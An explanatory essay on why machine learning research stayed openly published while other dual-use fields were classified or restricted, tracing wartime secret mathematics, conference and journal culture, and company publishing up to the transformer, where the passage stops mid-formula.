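# Why machine learning research stayed open when other dual-use fields were classified

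## What is the difference between open, restricted and classified research?

Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. A method for predicting how molecules bind can help someone design a medicine or a poison, and a method for finding software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the person who fixes them. Machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a person, has produced many such results. For decades its researchers published them at once, often with working code. Physicists working on nuclear weapons were not free to do this, and cryptographers and biologists have had to argue for the freedom to publish.

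Open research is available for anyone to read and use. Research is restricted when the scientist, an employer, a funder or a government limits who may have some part of the work or what they may do with it. Classified research is a much narrower category, in which a government limits the information by law to people who hold a security clearance (official permission granted after a background check) and need the information for their work. Most research that is not open is not classified.

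### What a machine learning project produces

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, describes a typical project. Researchers begin with an idea for changing a model's architecture or the way it learns. They train a model with that change, test it on standard tasks such as reading comprehension, and compare its scores with those of similar models. They then write a paper, usually about eight pages long. By then they also have the training code, the training data, and the weights, which are the learned numbers, sometimes billions of them, that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The owner can instead keep the weights on its own computers and give other people access to the running model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program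 send requests to another.

A paper lets a skilled reader try to rebuild the model. Code makes that easier, but training a large model may still take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or far more, so the field came to expect researchers to upload the weights as well. A company that provides access to a model through accounts can later close them, but it cannot recall a paper, code or weights that thousands of people have copied.

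AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them, shows how one project can be open in some of these layers and closed in others. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published the paper in the journal *Nature* on 8 May 2024. The data were open. According to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, all the scientific datasets behind the model's training came from free public sources. The idea was mostly open too, since the supplement contained pseudocode, a step-by-step description of the algorithms that a computer cannot run as it stands. The companies kept the code and the weights private. Access was partly open. People could use the model for non-commercial purposes through a free website, which capped them at ten predictions a day and limited which molecules they could enter.

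Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) describes a group of scientists' objections to this. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The group wrote to *Nature* that turning the pseudocode into working software would take months, and that even then it might not be possible to validate the result fully. The journal's editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, answered that its policy allows exceptions and that editors consider biosecurity, among other factors, when granting them.

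In November 2024 the companies opened more of AlphaFold 3. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Addendum*, announced the release of the inference code, which runs a trained model but does not train one. Anyone could use that code under a Creative Commons licence, but academics needed Google's permission to get the weights, as VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind open sources AlphaFold 3* reported. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced IsoDDE, a stronger system for drug discovery, but this time withheld even the idea behind it. Its 27-page technical report contains impressive results and very little about the method. "The problem, of course, is that we know nothing of the details," the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi said in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*.

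So "open" is nearly useless as a description unless one knows which layer it refers to. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems whose makers release the training data, architecture, training code, weights and documentation. The Swiss model Apertus 1.5 comes close. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), its developers release the weights and code under a permissive licence and identify a public source for every training dataset, although they gate the download. Open-weight models are far more common. Anyone may download their weights, but their makers usually keep the training data private. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence conditions and without training code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not count them as open source in the usual sense. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) proposes using "completeness"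 for how many components a developer releases and "openness" for how freely the licence lets others use them.

The weights probably matter most for dual-use questions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without the training code and data, but anyone who has the weights can repurpose it. So when a scientist who wants to check a published claim disagrees with an official who worries about misuse, the scientist is often talking about the code and data and the official about the weights.

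### Knowledge-control regimes

In his study of the Human Genome Project, the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner used the term "knowledge-control regime" for a set of rules, written or unwritten, that assigns rights and duties over knowledge. Military classification, patents and a therapist's duty of confidentiality are all examples. The Creative Commons licence is also one, because a regime can spread knowledge as well as confine it.

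The genome project's rules made data public but restricted who could publish on it first. *Reordering life* (Garcia Sancho Sanchez, 2018), a review of Hilgartner's book of that name, describes two of these rules. The Bermuda Principles of 1996 put sequence data into the public domain immediately, while the Fort Lauderdale Agreement of 2003 gave the sequencing centres the first right to publish on the data they had contributed. *Selective flows of knowledge in technoscientific interaction* (Hilgartner, 2012) examines how scientists reveal and conceal things in the same act, rather than treating secrecy and openness as two ends of a scale. The IsoDDE report fits that description well, because Isomorphic Labs showed its rivals what was possible without disclosing how to do it.

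Shevlane brought the concept to AI and found two regimes. Under the rules of conference publication, anyone may use a published idea, though its authors can demand a citation. The second regime was an informal expectation that researchers would upload their code and models, which companies did not always honour (Google kept a large collection of labelled images for internal use). Neither regime took risks to society into account. Shevlane knew of no attempt to change that before 2019, when the AI company OpenAI tried a staged release, publishing increasingly capable versions of a language model while watching for misuse. The dissertation draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021, so it is a better guide to the habits of academic machine learning than to what the largest companies do now.

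### The instruments of restriction

The table lists the main ways of holding research back, with the legal details as they stand in the United States.

| Instrument | Who decides | Whom it binds | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal silence | The scientist | The scientist, and colleagues who agree | None, though a rival may publish first |
| Journal or conference review | Editors, reviewers and organisers | Authors who submit there | Rejection |
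| Conditions on funding | The agency or foundation that pays | Those who take its money | Loss of present or future grants |
| Trade secrecy | The company | Employees, contractors and partners who owe it confidence | Dismissal, a lawsuit, prosecution for theft |
| Export control | Mainly the Commerce Department | Anyone who would send a controlled item or controlled knowledge abroad, or share it with a foreign national | Fines, prison, loss of the right to export |
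| Secrecy order | The patent office, at the request of a defence or security agency | The inventor who applied for the patent, and others who know of the order | Loss of the patent, a fine, up to two years in prison |
| Classification | Officials acting under a president's order; Congress, for nuclear weapons information | Chiefly people with clearances; for nuclear weapons information, anyone | Loss of clearance and job, prison for some disclosures |

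Before 1940, American scientists faced few restrictions on sharing their research. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, lists only three: the armed services classified a small amount of research, private companies kept trade secrets, and scientists temporarily withheld results so that competitors wouldn't get there first. Early in 1940, a few scientists began to keep results on nuclear fission out of the journals for a new reason, the fear of helping Germany build a bomb. No law required this, and voluntary secrecy works only while everyone who has the result takes part.

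Conference review is similarly easy to get around, because an author can post a rejected paper online the same day. NeurIPS, the most prestigious machine learning conference, began to review papers on ethical grounds in 2020. That year it accepted nearly 2,000 papers, while reviewers flagged 13 on ethical grounds and the conference rejected four of those. Funders have more control, since many laboratories cannot survive the loss of a grant, but they cannot stop a scientist who has private money.

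Trade secrecy and classification bind different people, though the two are often confused, perhaps because they look alike from outside. A company can sue an employee who takes its method, but it has no claim against a competitor who develops the same method independently. Gabriele Corso, whose non-profit company Boltz builds open-source rivals to AlphaFold 3, called IsoDDE a baseline to match and then surpass, and nobody needs a government's permission to try. If the information is classified, a competitor may have no lawful way to try, or may succeed and then be unable to publish.

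Under US export controls, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even in an American laboratory. *Classifying knowledge, creating secrets* (2011) argues that such rules create secret knowledge by dividing foreigners into those who may know and those who may not. Universities escape most of these rules because US policy leaves fundamental research (work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share) largely free. Companies that sell access to a model have less protection. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic took its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a government directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department, discussed the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations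 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after a review of the security concerns, as Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The government can impose a secrecy order on a private inventor who never took public money, but only if the inventor has applied for a patent. Machine learning researchers seldom apply for patents on the techniques they publish.

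Classification in the United States has two legal roots. Presidents issue executive orders that set the general rules for information the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act creates a category called Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Even so, the government cannot easily stop a newspaper or a scientist from publishing, because American courts presume against prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. Quist notes that the government may still be able to prosecute afterwards. Galison, in *Removing knowledge*, put the classified literature at five to ten times the size of the open literature that reaches libraries. That is one historian's rough estimate, and it doesn't measure how much secret science there is.

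In 2026 the US government asked leading AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption, an episode that fits no row of the table. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes a request and could not establish that every company had complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused. The pause is hard to call purely voluntary, even though refusing a request carries no formal penalty, because by VandeHei's account the same administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work, a condition governments have rarely placed on theoretical science.

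### Nuclear physics, cryptography and biology

Only nuclear weapons research really fits the description of a dual-use field that governments classified, though people sometimes describe cryptography and biology that way too, with machine learning as the exception. Academic cryptographers faced export controls and official pressure, and in the 1990s the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs. In biology, the pressure came mainly through grants, and the dispute has centred on gain-of-function experiments, which give a microbe new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between animals.

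| Field | Main instrument | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons physics | Classification by statute | Congress, in the Atomic Energy Act |
| Academic cryptography | Export control, which largely failed | The NSA and the departments that license exports, with researchers contesting them in court |
| Gain-of-function biology | Conditions on funding, with expert review | The government agencies that pay for the research |

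The table leaves out work inside government. Much of the NSA's own cryptography is highly classified, and a piece of mathematics can be secret within the agency even when students can read it in a university library.

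## Where did machine learning's habit of open publication come from?

Some of the mathematics now in machine learning textbooks was once secret. During the Second World War and the Cold War, governments paid mathematicians to aim guns and break codes, and this work produced methods for predicting signals, weighing evidence and learning from incomplete data. In each case the general method was openly published within about ten years, and what stayed secret for longer was mostly how governments had used it. This history therefore doesn't show that machine learning began as a classified field and later opened up.

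### The secret precursors

In September 1940, during the German air raids on Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. He went on to work on an anti-aircraft predictor, which Najafi and Galison (2003), in *The Ontology of the Enemy*, describe as a device for calculating where an enemy aircraft would be a few moments later, so that gunners could aim there. Wiener treated the aircraft's path as a series of measurements with a statistical pattern. In the simplest version of his method, the prediction is a weighted sum of past positions,

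a₀x(t) + a₁x(t−1) + a₂x(t−2) + …

and the mathematician picks the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. A good deal of machine learning still works like this, with vastly more weights and a computer to find them.

Wiener's report was ready in February 1942. According to Monoskop's online bibliography *Information theory*, Warren Weaver, a section head at the National Defense Research Committee, ordered it classified, and the committee printed 300 copies. Readers nicknamed the report the "Yellow Peril" after its yellow covers.

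The report was less secret than its classification suggests. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had already published on the same problem in a Paris journal, and Wiener wrote in *Comprehensive View of Prediction Theory* that he had started independently about a year later. Kolmogorov was mainly interested in how small the error could be. Wiener also showed how to reach that minimum and dealt with the instruments an automatic gun would need, so the classification protected the engineering more than the theory. *John W. Tukey's Work on Time Series and Spectrum Analysis* recounts that Tukey, a statistician, came across the report while working on gunnery at Princeton. Claude Shannon cited it in 1948 in the paper that founded information theory, and Wiener published it as a book in 1949.

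By then Wiener had doubts about sharing his work at all. In an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) refused to send one of his wartime papers to an engineer who was working on guided missiles. He admitted that the refusal was only a protest, since the engineer could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, and added that he did not expect to publish any future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". But he also opposed classification, and wrote, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." The military had stopped scientists on related projects, and even on the same project, from talking freely to one another, and he thought that science would eventually die if this went on in peacetime.

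At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and Jack Good used Bayesian statistics, which had fallen out of favour in Britain before the war. A codebreaker starts with the odds that a guess about the cipher is right, and updates them with each piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the guess is right) ÷ P(evidence if the guess is wrong)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a clerk can add up the weight of many small clues. Turing probably wrote his account of these methods in 1941 or 1942, according to The National Archives' *The applications of probability to cryptography part 1*. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, withheld it because of "continuing sensitivity" and released it in 2012 for the centenary of Turing's birth, according to The National Archives' *Alan Turing Wartime Research Papers Released by GCHQ*.

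The ideas became public about sixty years before the paper did. Shiu (2024), in *The Legacy of Bletchley Park on UK Mathematics*, describes how Good drafted a book on weighing evidence in 1946, showed it to Turing and two other Bletchley colleagues, and thanked them in the preface without mentioning where they had worked together. Cambridge University Press rejected the book, and another publisher released it in 1950. One reviewer predicted that statisticians in general would not accept the approach. Good was not allowed to give the best argument for the method, which was that it had helped to break German ciphers. Secrecy therefore probably slowed the spread of Bayesian statistics even after the mathematics was in print.

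Hidden Markov models, which dominated speech recognition for about two decades, came out of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit whose mathematicians in Princeton worked on codes for the NSA. These models describe a process that moves between hidden states, each of which produces observable output with certain probabilities. In speech, the hidden states might be the parts of a word and the output the sound that reaches a microphone.

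In 1963 one of the Princeton mathematicians, Lloyd Welch, found a way to learn the probabilities from the output alone. A colleague, Jack Ferguson, explained it sixty years later in *A conversation with John (jack) Ferguson about Lloyd Welch* (2023). The computer starts with guesses, which can be random. It uses them to work out, for every moment in the recording, how likely it is that the process moved from state i to state j, given everything that came before and after. Then it replaces its guess with

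new probability of moving from i to j = expected moves from i to j ÷ expected moves out of i

and starts again. Welch had only an informal argument that this should work. Leonard Baum, another colleague, wanted a proof that each round makes the observed data more probable, and he put the problem to visiting mathematicians until one of them, Jack Eagon, found one.

Government censors had to approve every paper. They cleared Baum's from 1966 onwards, but others did not appear. Ferguson recalled that Baum and Welch never wrote a joint unclassified paper, and pointedly declined to discuss their other joint papers. The group also extended the method without publishing much of what it found. In 1977 three outsiders, Arthur Dempster, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin, published a more general method called EM, which is now standard in statistics. Baum took their wording as an insult to his group for having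 missed it. Researchers who withhold results, whether by choice or because of a censor, risk others publishing first.

At Carnegie Mellon University, Jim Baker read Baum's papers and applied the method to speech, then took it to IBM. According to Rabiner's *The Hidden Markov Model*, few others used it until 1980, when IDA received special permission to invite selected researchers to a course of lectures. Three Bell Labs engineers attended, and two of them taught their colleagues, who published a series of improvements. By the early 1990s most speech recognition systems used the method. Paul's *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* even combined a tutorial with a description of the recogniser at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which works mainly for the Defense Department.

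### Military money without military secrecy

Besides secret work, the armed forces funded much of the artificial intelligence research at American universities, and they mostly let the researchers publish it. The US Navy paid for the perceptron, an early neural network, and presented it to the press in July 1958. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) became the main funder of the large AI groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Members of these groups wrote theses, circulated technical reports and took foreign students. ARPA wanted trained people and basic research, and there was probably little worth hiding in a program that stacked blocks or proved simple theorems.

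Around 1970, protests against the Vietnam War led universities to separate themselves further from classified work. In April 1969 Stanford students occupied a laboratory that did secret research on electronic warfare. The university then ended classified research on campus, and in 1970 it cut its ties with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had many military contracts. At MIT, protesters objected to the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for missiles. MIT made that laboratory a separate organisation but kept the Lincoln Laboratory.

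The protests protected a habit of open publication that academic AI already had. Afterwards, a professor who wanted to do secret work generally had to do it outside the university. But even SRI, which was free to take classified contracts after 1970, went on publishing its research on robots and planning.

DARPA did more to shape the habit in the 1980s, when it began to run much of its speech research as a series of public tests. With the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), it gave every team the same recordings to train on. The teams then ran their systems on new recordings, and NIST scored the results with the same formula for everyone, usually the word error rate:

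(S + D + I) ÷ N

Here S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number actually spoken. A system that gets five words wrong, misses three and adds two in a passage of 100 words has an error rate of 10%. Afterwards the teams met at a workshop and explained what they had done.

The tests let a military agency see whether the research it funded was producing results. They also made it hard for teams to keep their methods secret, because a team that did well had to explain its methods to its rivals, who could try them before the next round. The data had to be unclassified so that university teams could use them. One early task used spoken questions about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and later ones used people reading aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. Teams from Britain and France eventually took part.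 Several laboratories also gave away their software, including Cambridge's Hidden Markov Model Toolkit and Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx.

Public benchmarks spread to the rest of machine learning. When everyone tests on the same data, an unknown researcher can show in one table that a new method beats the old ones, and anyone who doubts the result can run the test again.

### Free journals and open reviews

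In 1987 researchers from physics, neuroscience, engineering and computer science met in Denver for the first conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, then called NIPS and now NeurIPS. It grew out of a small, invitation-only workshop. In the same period the commercial journal *Machine Learning* was becoming the field's leading journal, and its board later fell out with the publisher over who could read it.

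On 8 October 2001, forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned together. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Stuart Russell. They complained that universities had to pay $1,050 a year for full access, and individuals $120, when the internet could deliver papers to everyone. None of the money went to the authors. They asked colleagues to support the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which had started in 2000. It was free to read online, let authors keep their copyright, and sold a printed edition through MIT Press.

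The people they left behind thought this was unfair. Holte (2001), the executive editor of *Machine Learning*, pointed out in *Response to Machine Learning journal board resignation* that authors could put their papers on their own websites, and that the publisher, Kluwer, posted every paper free from acceptance until it appeared in print. Kluwer (2001) added that it encouraged authors to post their work and was raising library prices by less than 5% for over 15% more content. Holte had a point, since a determined reader could probably get most new papers for free. But Kluwer's free copies stayed up for only about six months, and after that a reader without a subscription depended on the author having posted one. Both sides wanted people to read the papers, but they disagreed about who should control the final version and what it should cost.

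Machine learning took its preprint server from physics. Paul Ginsparg started arXiv in 1991 at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had built the first atomic bombs, so that physicists could read one another's papers before journals published them. Moderators check that a paper belongs on arXiv, but it isn't peer reviewed, and it normally appears within a few days. arXiv added a computer science section in 1998, and by the 2010s machine learning researchers were routinely posting their papers there.

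In 2013 Yann LeCun and Bengio founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which made the reviewing public as well. It used OpenReview, a website built by the group of Andrew McCallum, another of the forty who had resigned in 2001. Anyone can read the submissions there, along with the anonymous reviews and the authors' replies, so a dangerous result is already public when the reviewers first see it.

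The next revolt was against *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal that Springer Nature had announced but not yet launched. In April 2018 the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, also one of the forty, organised a statement whose signatories promised not to submit to the journal, review for it or edit it. The statement went online on 28 April and soon had more than 1,600 names, including LeCun's, according to Asian Scientist. Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018) reported more than 2,500 by 9 May, and Price (2018), in *Why are AI Researchers Boycotting a New Nature Journal*, quoted a count from *Science* of about 3,000 by 15 May. At the end of the month Lawrence (2018), in *Why thousands of AI researchers are boycotting the new Nature journal*, still gave the total as "more than 3,000", so most people who were going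 to sign had probably done so within about two weeks.

The statement also rejected journals that are free to read but charge authors. Springer Nature answered that a very selective journal is expensive to run and that spreading the cost over many readers was fairer than charging a few authors. Ginsparg applauded the boycott as principled but doubted that the signatories could have journals that cost nobody anything. Servers are cheap, he told *Science*, but systematic quality control takes labour and "costs real money". *Nature Machine Intelligence* still began publishing in January 2019.

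### From deadline to citation

Journals matter less in machine learning than these disputes suggest. Most researchers care more about a few large conferences, which review full papers and reject most of them. The way these conferences work explains much of why researchers publish so fast.

Shevlane found that researchers plan their year around conference deadlines. They spend a few months on a paper, submit it, and start another. NeurIPS, for example, usually stops taking submissions in May. A doctoral student who has an idea in February for a better way to train a model therefore has about three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a short paper. If the paper is late, it has to wait for the next conference. The student's professor may have several students working towards the same deadline, and may need their papers for the next grant application. Another member of the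 group may be applying for jobs in the autumn and want the paper accepted before employers read the applications.

A student who finishes a paper can post it on arXiv without waiting for a conference's decision. Conferences generally tolerate this, although their reviewers are not supposed to know who wrote the papers. The preprint's date helps if anyone later disputes who was first. Other people can build on the work months before the conference meets, a professor can cite it in a grant proposal, and a job applicant can show it to employers.

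The reviewers then judge whether the idea is new, whether the experiments support it, and usually whether it beats earlier methods on the standard benchmarks. They have grounds to reject a paper that leaves out an important step, whatever the author's reason. Harm to society was not among the criteria until NeurIPS added its ethics review in 2020.

Authors often link to their code at the bottom of the paper, and reviewers like to see it. By 2021 NeurIPS was telling authors that if a main result depended on an experiment, it was best practice to include the code that produced it. Releasing code takes work, but it helps the researchers who do it. People comparing a new method with existing ones will use whatever code runs without trouble and cite the paper it came from, so a student who releases working code can gain citations. A professor's group may become the supplier of the standard software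 for a whole topic. Good code also demonstrates a job applicant's programming skill, which a list of papers can't.

Authors who give their ideas away mostly get citations in return. Universities and some company laboratories consider publications when they decide on promotions. Shevlane quotes a job advertisement in which Facebook preferred applicants with first-author papers at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. An unpublished result, however good, counts for almost nothing in these decisions.

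Researchers are afraid of being scooped, which means that someone else publishes the same result first. Thousands of people work on the same benchmarks with the same software and read the same new papers on the same morning, so two groups often have the same idea at about the same time. An experiment that needs no laboratory animals or special equipment may take only days. If another group publishes first, a researcher's result is no longer new, and reviewers are much less interested in it.

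If there is a 5% chance each month that somebody else will post the student's idea, the risk of being scooped over a six-month delay is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The 5% is made up, and the true figure must vary widely by topic. But a doctoral student may write only a handful of papers, and losing one can matter for a first job. A student who waits because the result might be dangerous bears that risk alone. Any benefit goes to everybody else, and most of it disappears if a rival publishes anyway.

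Shevlane describes the conference system as a kind of structured anarchy and, following the philosopher Michael Polanyi, compares it to a market, in which many people coordinate their work without anyone giving orders. This makes the system very good at producing research quickly, but it also means that no one person can change the habit of open publication or tell the whole field to wait.

### Principle and self-interest

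Many researchers would say they publish openly because they believe in it. *Boycott highlights AI's publishing rebellion*, a *Science* article on the 2018 boycott, similarly traced the field's publishing habits to the rebellious hacker culture in which computer science began. The alternative explanation is that openness had few drawbacks and helped people's careers, and that the principles came afterwards.

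Self-interest can't fully explain why machine learning researchers made their papers free. Biologists also compete to be first and need citations, yet for decades they sent their best papers to journals that most of the public could not afford. Scientists have to publish to build a career, but they can do so without making their papers free. The forty editors had little to gain personally from giving up their seats on what was then the leading journal in their field, and they seem to have sincerely believed that readers shouldn't have to pay for papers.

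The principle was also fairly easy to hold. JMLR was already running when the editors resigned. In 2018 the signatories were turning down a journal that hadn't published anything yet, and the geneticist Christoph Lippert told Times Higher Education that researchers in the field were not used to famous journals. Another critic, Daniel Roy, worried that the *Nature* name would come to dominate decisions about careers, as it had in other fields. People who had built their careers on conference papers had an obvious interest in preventing that, whatever they thought about subscriptions.

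A better test is what researchers do when openness is inconvenient or against their interests. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observed that few researchers or laboratories always released a complete system that others could run, and that many papers came without the models, data or code needed for a straightforward replication. The reasons were often practical or commercial. Tidying code takes time away from the next paper, and a company may want to keep its data to itself, though the commercial reasons became much stronger later. Researchers shared code and data less reliably than papers, which one would not expect if principle had been the main cause of openness.

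Career incentives don't fully explain the openness either. Baum, a mathematician at IDA, cared about credit as much as any professor, and anyone who read about his method could easily copy it. But his employer's censors decided what he could publish, and some of his group's work never came out. University researchers in machine learning had the same ambitions, and the Defense Department often funded them too, but they had no censor. The lack of a censor probably mattered more than anything the researchers believed. Once they were free to publish, competition made them do it quickly, and their convictions help explain why they let everyone read the results for free.

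None of this required anyone to decide that dangerous results should be published. Neither the editors' letter of 2001 nor the statement of 2018 mentions misuse. The letter is about subscription prices, copyright and the reach of the internet, and the statement is about fees for readers and authors.

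## Why did rival companies publish their research, and why do they now withhold more of it?

University researchers were free to publish, but many left for companies, which can forbid their staff to publish. In 2004 about a fifth of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) points out that large companies were taking on more basic research in AI, after about thirty years in which large companies in other fields had left more of it to universities. At the leading AI conferences, the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

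Google and Facebook (now Meta) made nearly all their money from advertising, so a rival that copied a method from one of their image recognition papers wasn't copying anything they sold. Publishing became a much greater threat to revenue once companies started selling access to the models themselves. Most of them now withhold details they would have published ten years ago, and they cite both safety and competition as reasons.

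### Hiring people who wanted to publish

In December 2013 Facebook put Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, in charge of a new AI laboratory. *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (Lever, 2013) reported that the company wanted to use its enormous store of data. LeCun told The Next Web that he was largely free to organise the laboratory as he liked, and he made open research central to it. According to Business Insider, he said that the laboratory required its scientists to publish. He argued that a scientist's career depends on intellectual impact, so a company that hires scientists and then forbids them to discuss their work will "basically ruin their career".

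Apple took longer to start publishing. In October 2016 it hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon, and that December he showed a slide at the NIPS conference in Barcelona that read, "Can we publish? Yes. Do we engage with academia? Yes" (domain-b, *Apple to start publishing its AI research*, 2016). Salakhutdinov said the purpose was to attract and keep talented people (SiliconANGLE, *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research*, 2016). The first paper came out within weeks (Reisinger, *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*, 2016). It described how to make computer-generated pictures realistic enough to train a model on, and it revealed nothing about future products.

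Economists had already noticed that scientists will accept lower pay in exchange for the right to publish. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) describes the usual view, in which managers want secrecy, scientists want openness, and the two sides bargain. Machine learning researchers were scarce in the 2010s, so they could bargain hard, and Apple's reversal is a clear example of this.

### Data, computers and free software

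A company could also publish a method and still be the only one able to use it well. When Google gave away its machine learning software, TensorFlow, in 2015, the entrepreneur Lukas Biewald told BigDATAwire (2015) that the company wasn't risking much. He argued that competitive advantage was moving from algorithms to data, and he expected companies to give away more and more of their algorithms as a result.

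Computing power also protected companies that published their research. By 2021 the average company model for recognising images was 29 times as large as the average university one. A professor could read how Google had trained a model but lack the computing power to train it. Companies had much less of this protection from one another, since Facebook and Microsoft had data centres and users of their own. Among companies of that size, publishing was probably more of an exchange, in which each gave up some secrets and could read what the others published.

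Google had learned that publishing a paper without the software could backfire. In the 2000s it published papers on how it stored and processed huge amounts of data but kept the software private. Outsiders used the papers to build their own version, called Hadoop. Rajat Monga, who led the TensorFlow team, said in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Rajat Monga* that Google thought its own technology was far better, but customers had got used to Hadoop. He said that when Google began selling its original database, Bigtable, as a cloud service, it had to support commands designed for the copy.

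Google published its research and also released the code for TensorFlow, its machine learning software. *TensorFlow* (Dean and Monga, 2015) announced that anyone could use the software under a permissive licence, and that Google's own researchers used it in all their experiments. Students who learned TensorFlow at university would already know Google's tools if they later joined the company, and Google Cloud made sure that TensorFlow ran well on its machines.

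Facebook's rival package, PyTorch, became even more popular with researchers. Outsiders did only a small part of the work on it, so free labour was probably not the main benefit to Facebook. Yue and Nagle (2025) found in *Igniting Innovation* that about a third of the 4,138 people who contributed to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023 worked for Meta, and that they made over 70% of the changes to the code. Staff at 72 other important companies made about 7%.

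In September 2022 Meta unexpectedly handed control of PyTorch to the non-profit Linux Foundation. The code was free both before and after, so Yue and Nagle could isolate the effect of control. Participation by outside companies rose by about 25%, and the increase came from chipmakers. Companies that used PyTorch in their products contributed no more than before. A chipmaker has to spend a lot to make its chips work with PyTorch, and it loses that money if the owner later changes the software to suit itself. Meta's own participation eventually fell sharply. A company can therefore use free software to get others to build around a standard, but it may have to give up some control first.

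### What companies got back

Companies also benefited from other people's follow-up research. Shvadron studied US public companies from 1990 to 2012 and found that their own patents cited only 7% of their scientific papers. Another 33% were useful indirectly, because outsiders built on the paper and the company later cited the outsiders' work in a patent.

IBM's discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986 shows how large this effect can be. Sixteen IBM patents cited the original paper, and Shvadron puts their value to the company at $146 million. Scientists elsewhere wrote 6,166 papers that cited that paper. A further 563 IBM patents drew on those papers, and the patents related to them were worth about $1.9 billion.

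It is difficult to prove that outside research caused a company's later success, because a promising discovery attracts both outsiders and the company's own money. Shvadron addresses this problem by using printed journals, whose editors assigned papers to issues more or less at random. A paper that happened to appear beside the work of a famous scientist got more readers, citations and follow-up research, for reasons unrelated to its quality. The companies that published these papers went on to invest more in science, did better at patenting and kept more of their researchers. This suggests that publishing makes it harder for rivals to poach staff, contrary to what managers often fear.

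Shvadron's data cover every field of science and end in 2012, just as modern neural networks were taking off, so they are only indirect evidence about Google and Facebook. But Shvadron found that companies gained most in young fields and where they had strong research of their own, and both conditions fit AI in the 2010s well. The finding also suggests that the benefit should shrink as a field matures.

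For AI itself, there is better evidence on how companies contributed to science than on how research affected their profits. Yue (2023), in *I, Google*, found that papers at top AI conferences received 115 citations on average if a company took part and 38 if none did. Because companies had hired many of the best researchers, Yue also studied 3,965 people who worked for a university and a company at the same time, comparing the papers each person wrote with their company team and their university team. The company papers still received 12% to 44% more citations, depending on the method. Most of the original gap came from who the companies had hired, and a smaller part probably came from their data, computers and engineers.

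One of Yue's examples is a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google on distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Researchers at Cornell had published the idea nearly a decade earlier. Hinton's team used Google's speech and image data to show that it worked for neural networks at scale, and Google had a use for models small enough to run on a phone. Because the paper was public, everyone else could use the improved method too.

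### The transformer

In June 2017 eight researchers working at Google posted a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*. It introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

Most earlier translation systems read a sentence one word at a time and carried a summary forward. This was slow, because the computer couldn't start on the tenth word until it had finished the ninth. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once. For each word it computes three lists of numbers, which the paper calls a query, a key and a value. It decides how much attention one word should pay to another, word j, by comparing the first word's query q with the other word's key kⱼ:

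weight on word j = exp(q·kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ [sum of exp(q·k ÷ √d) over all the words]

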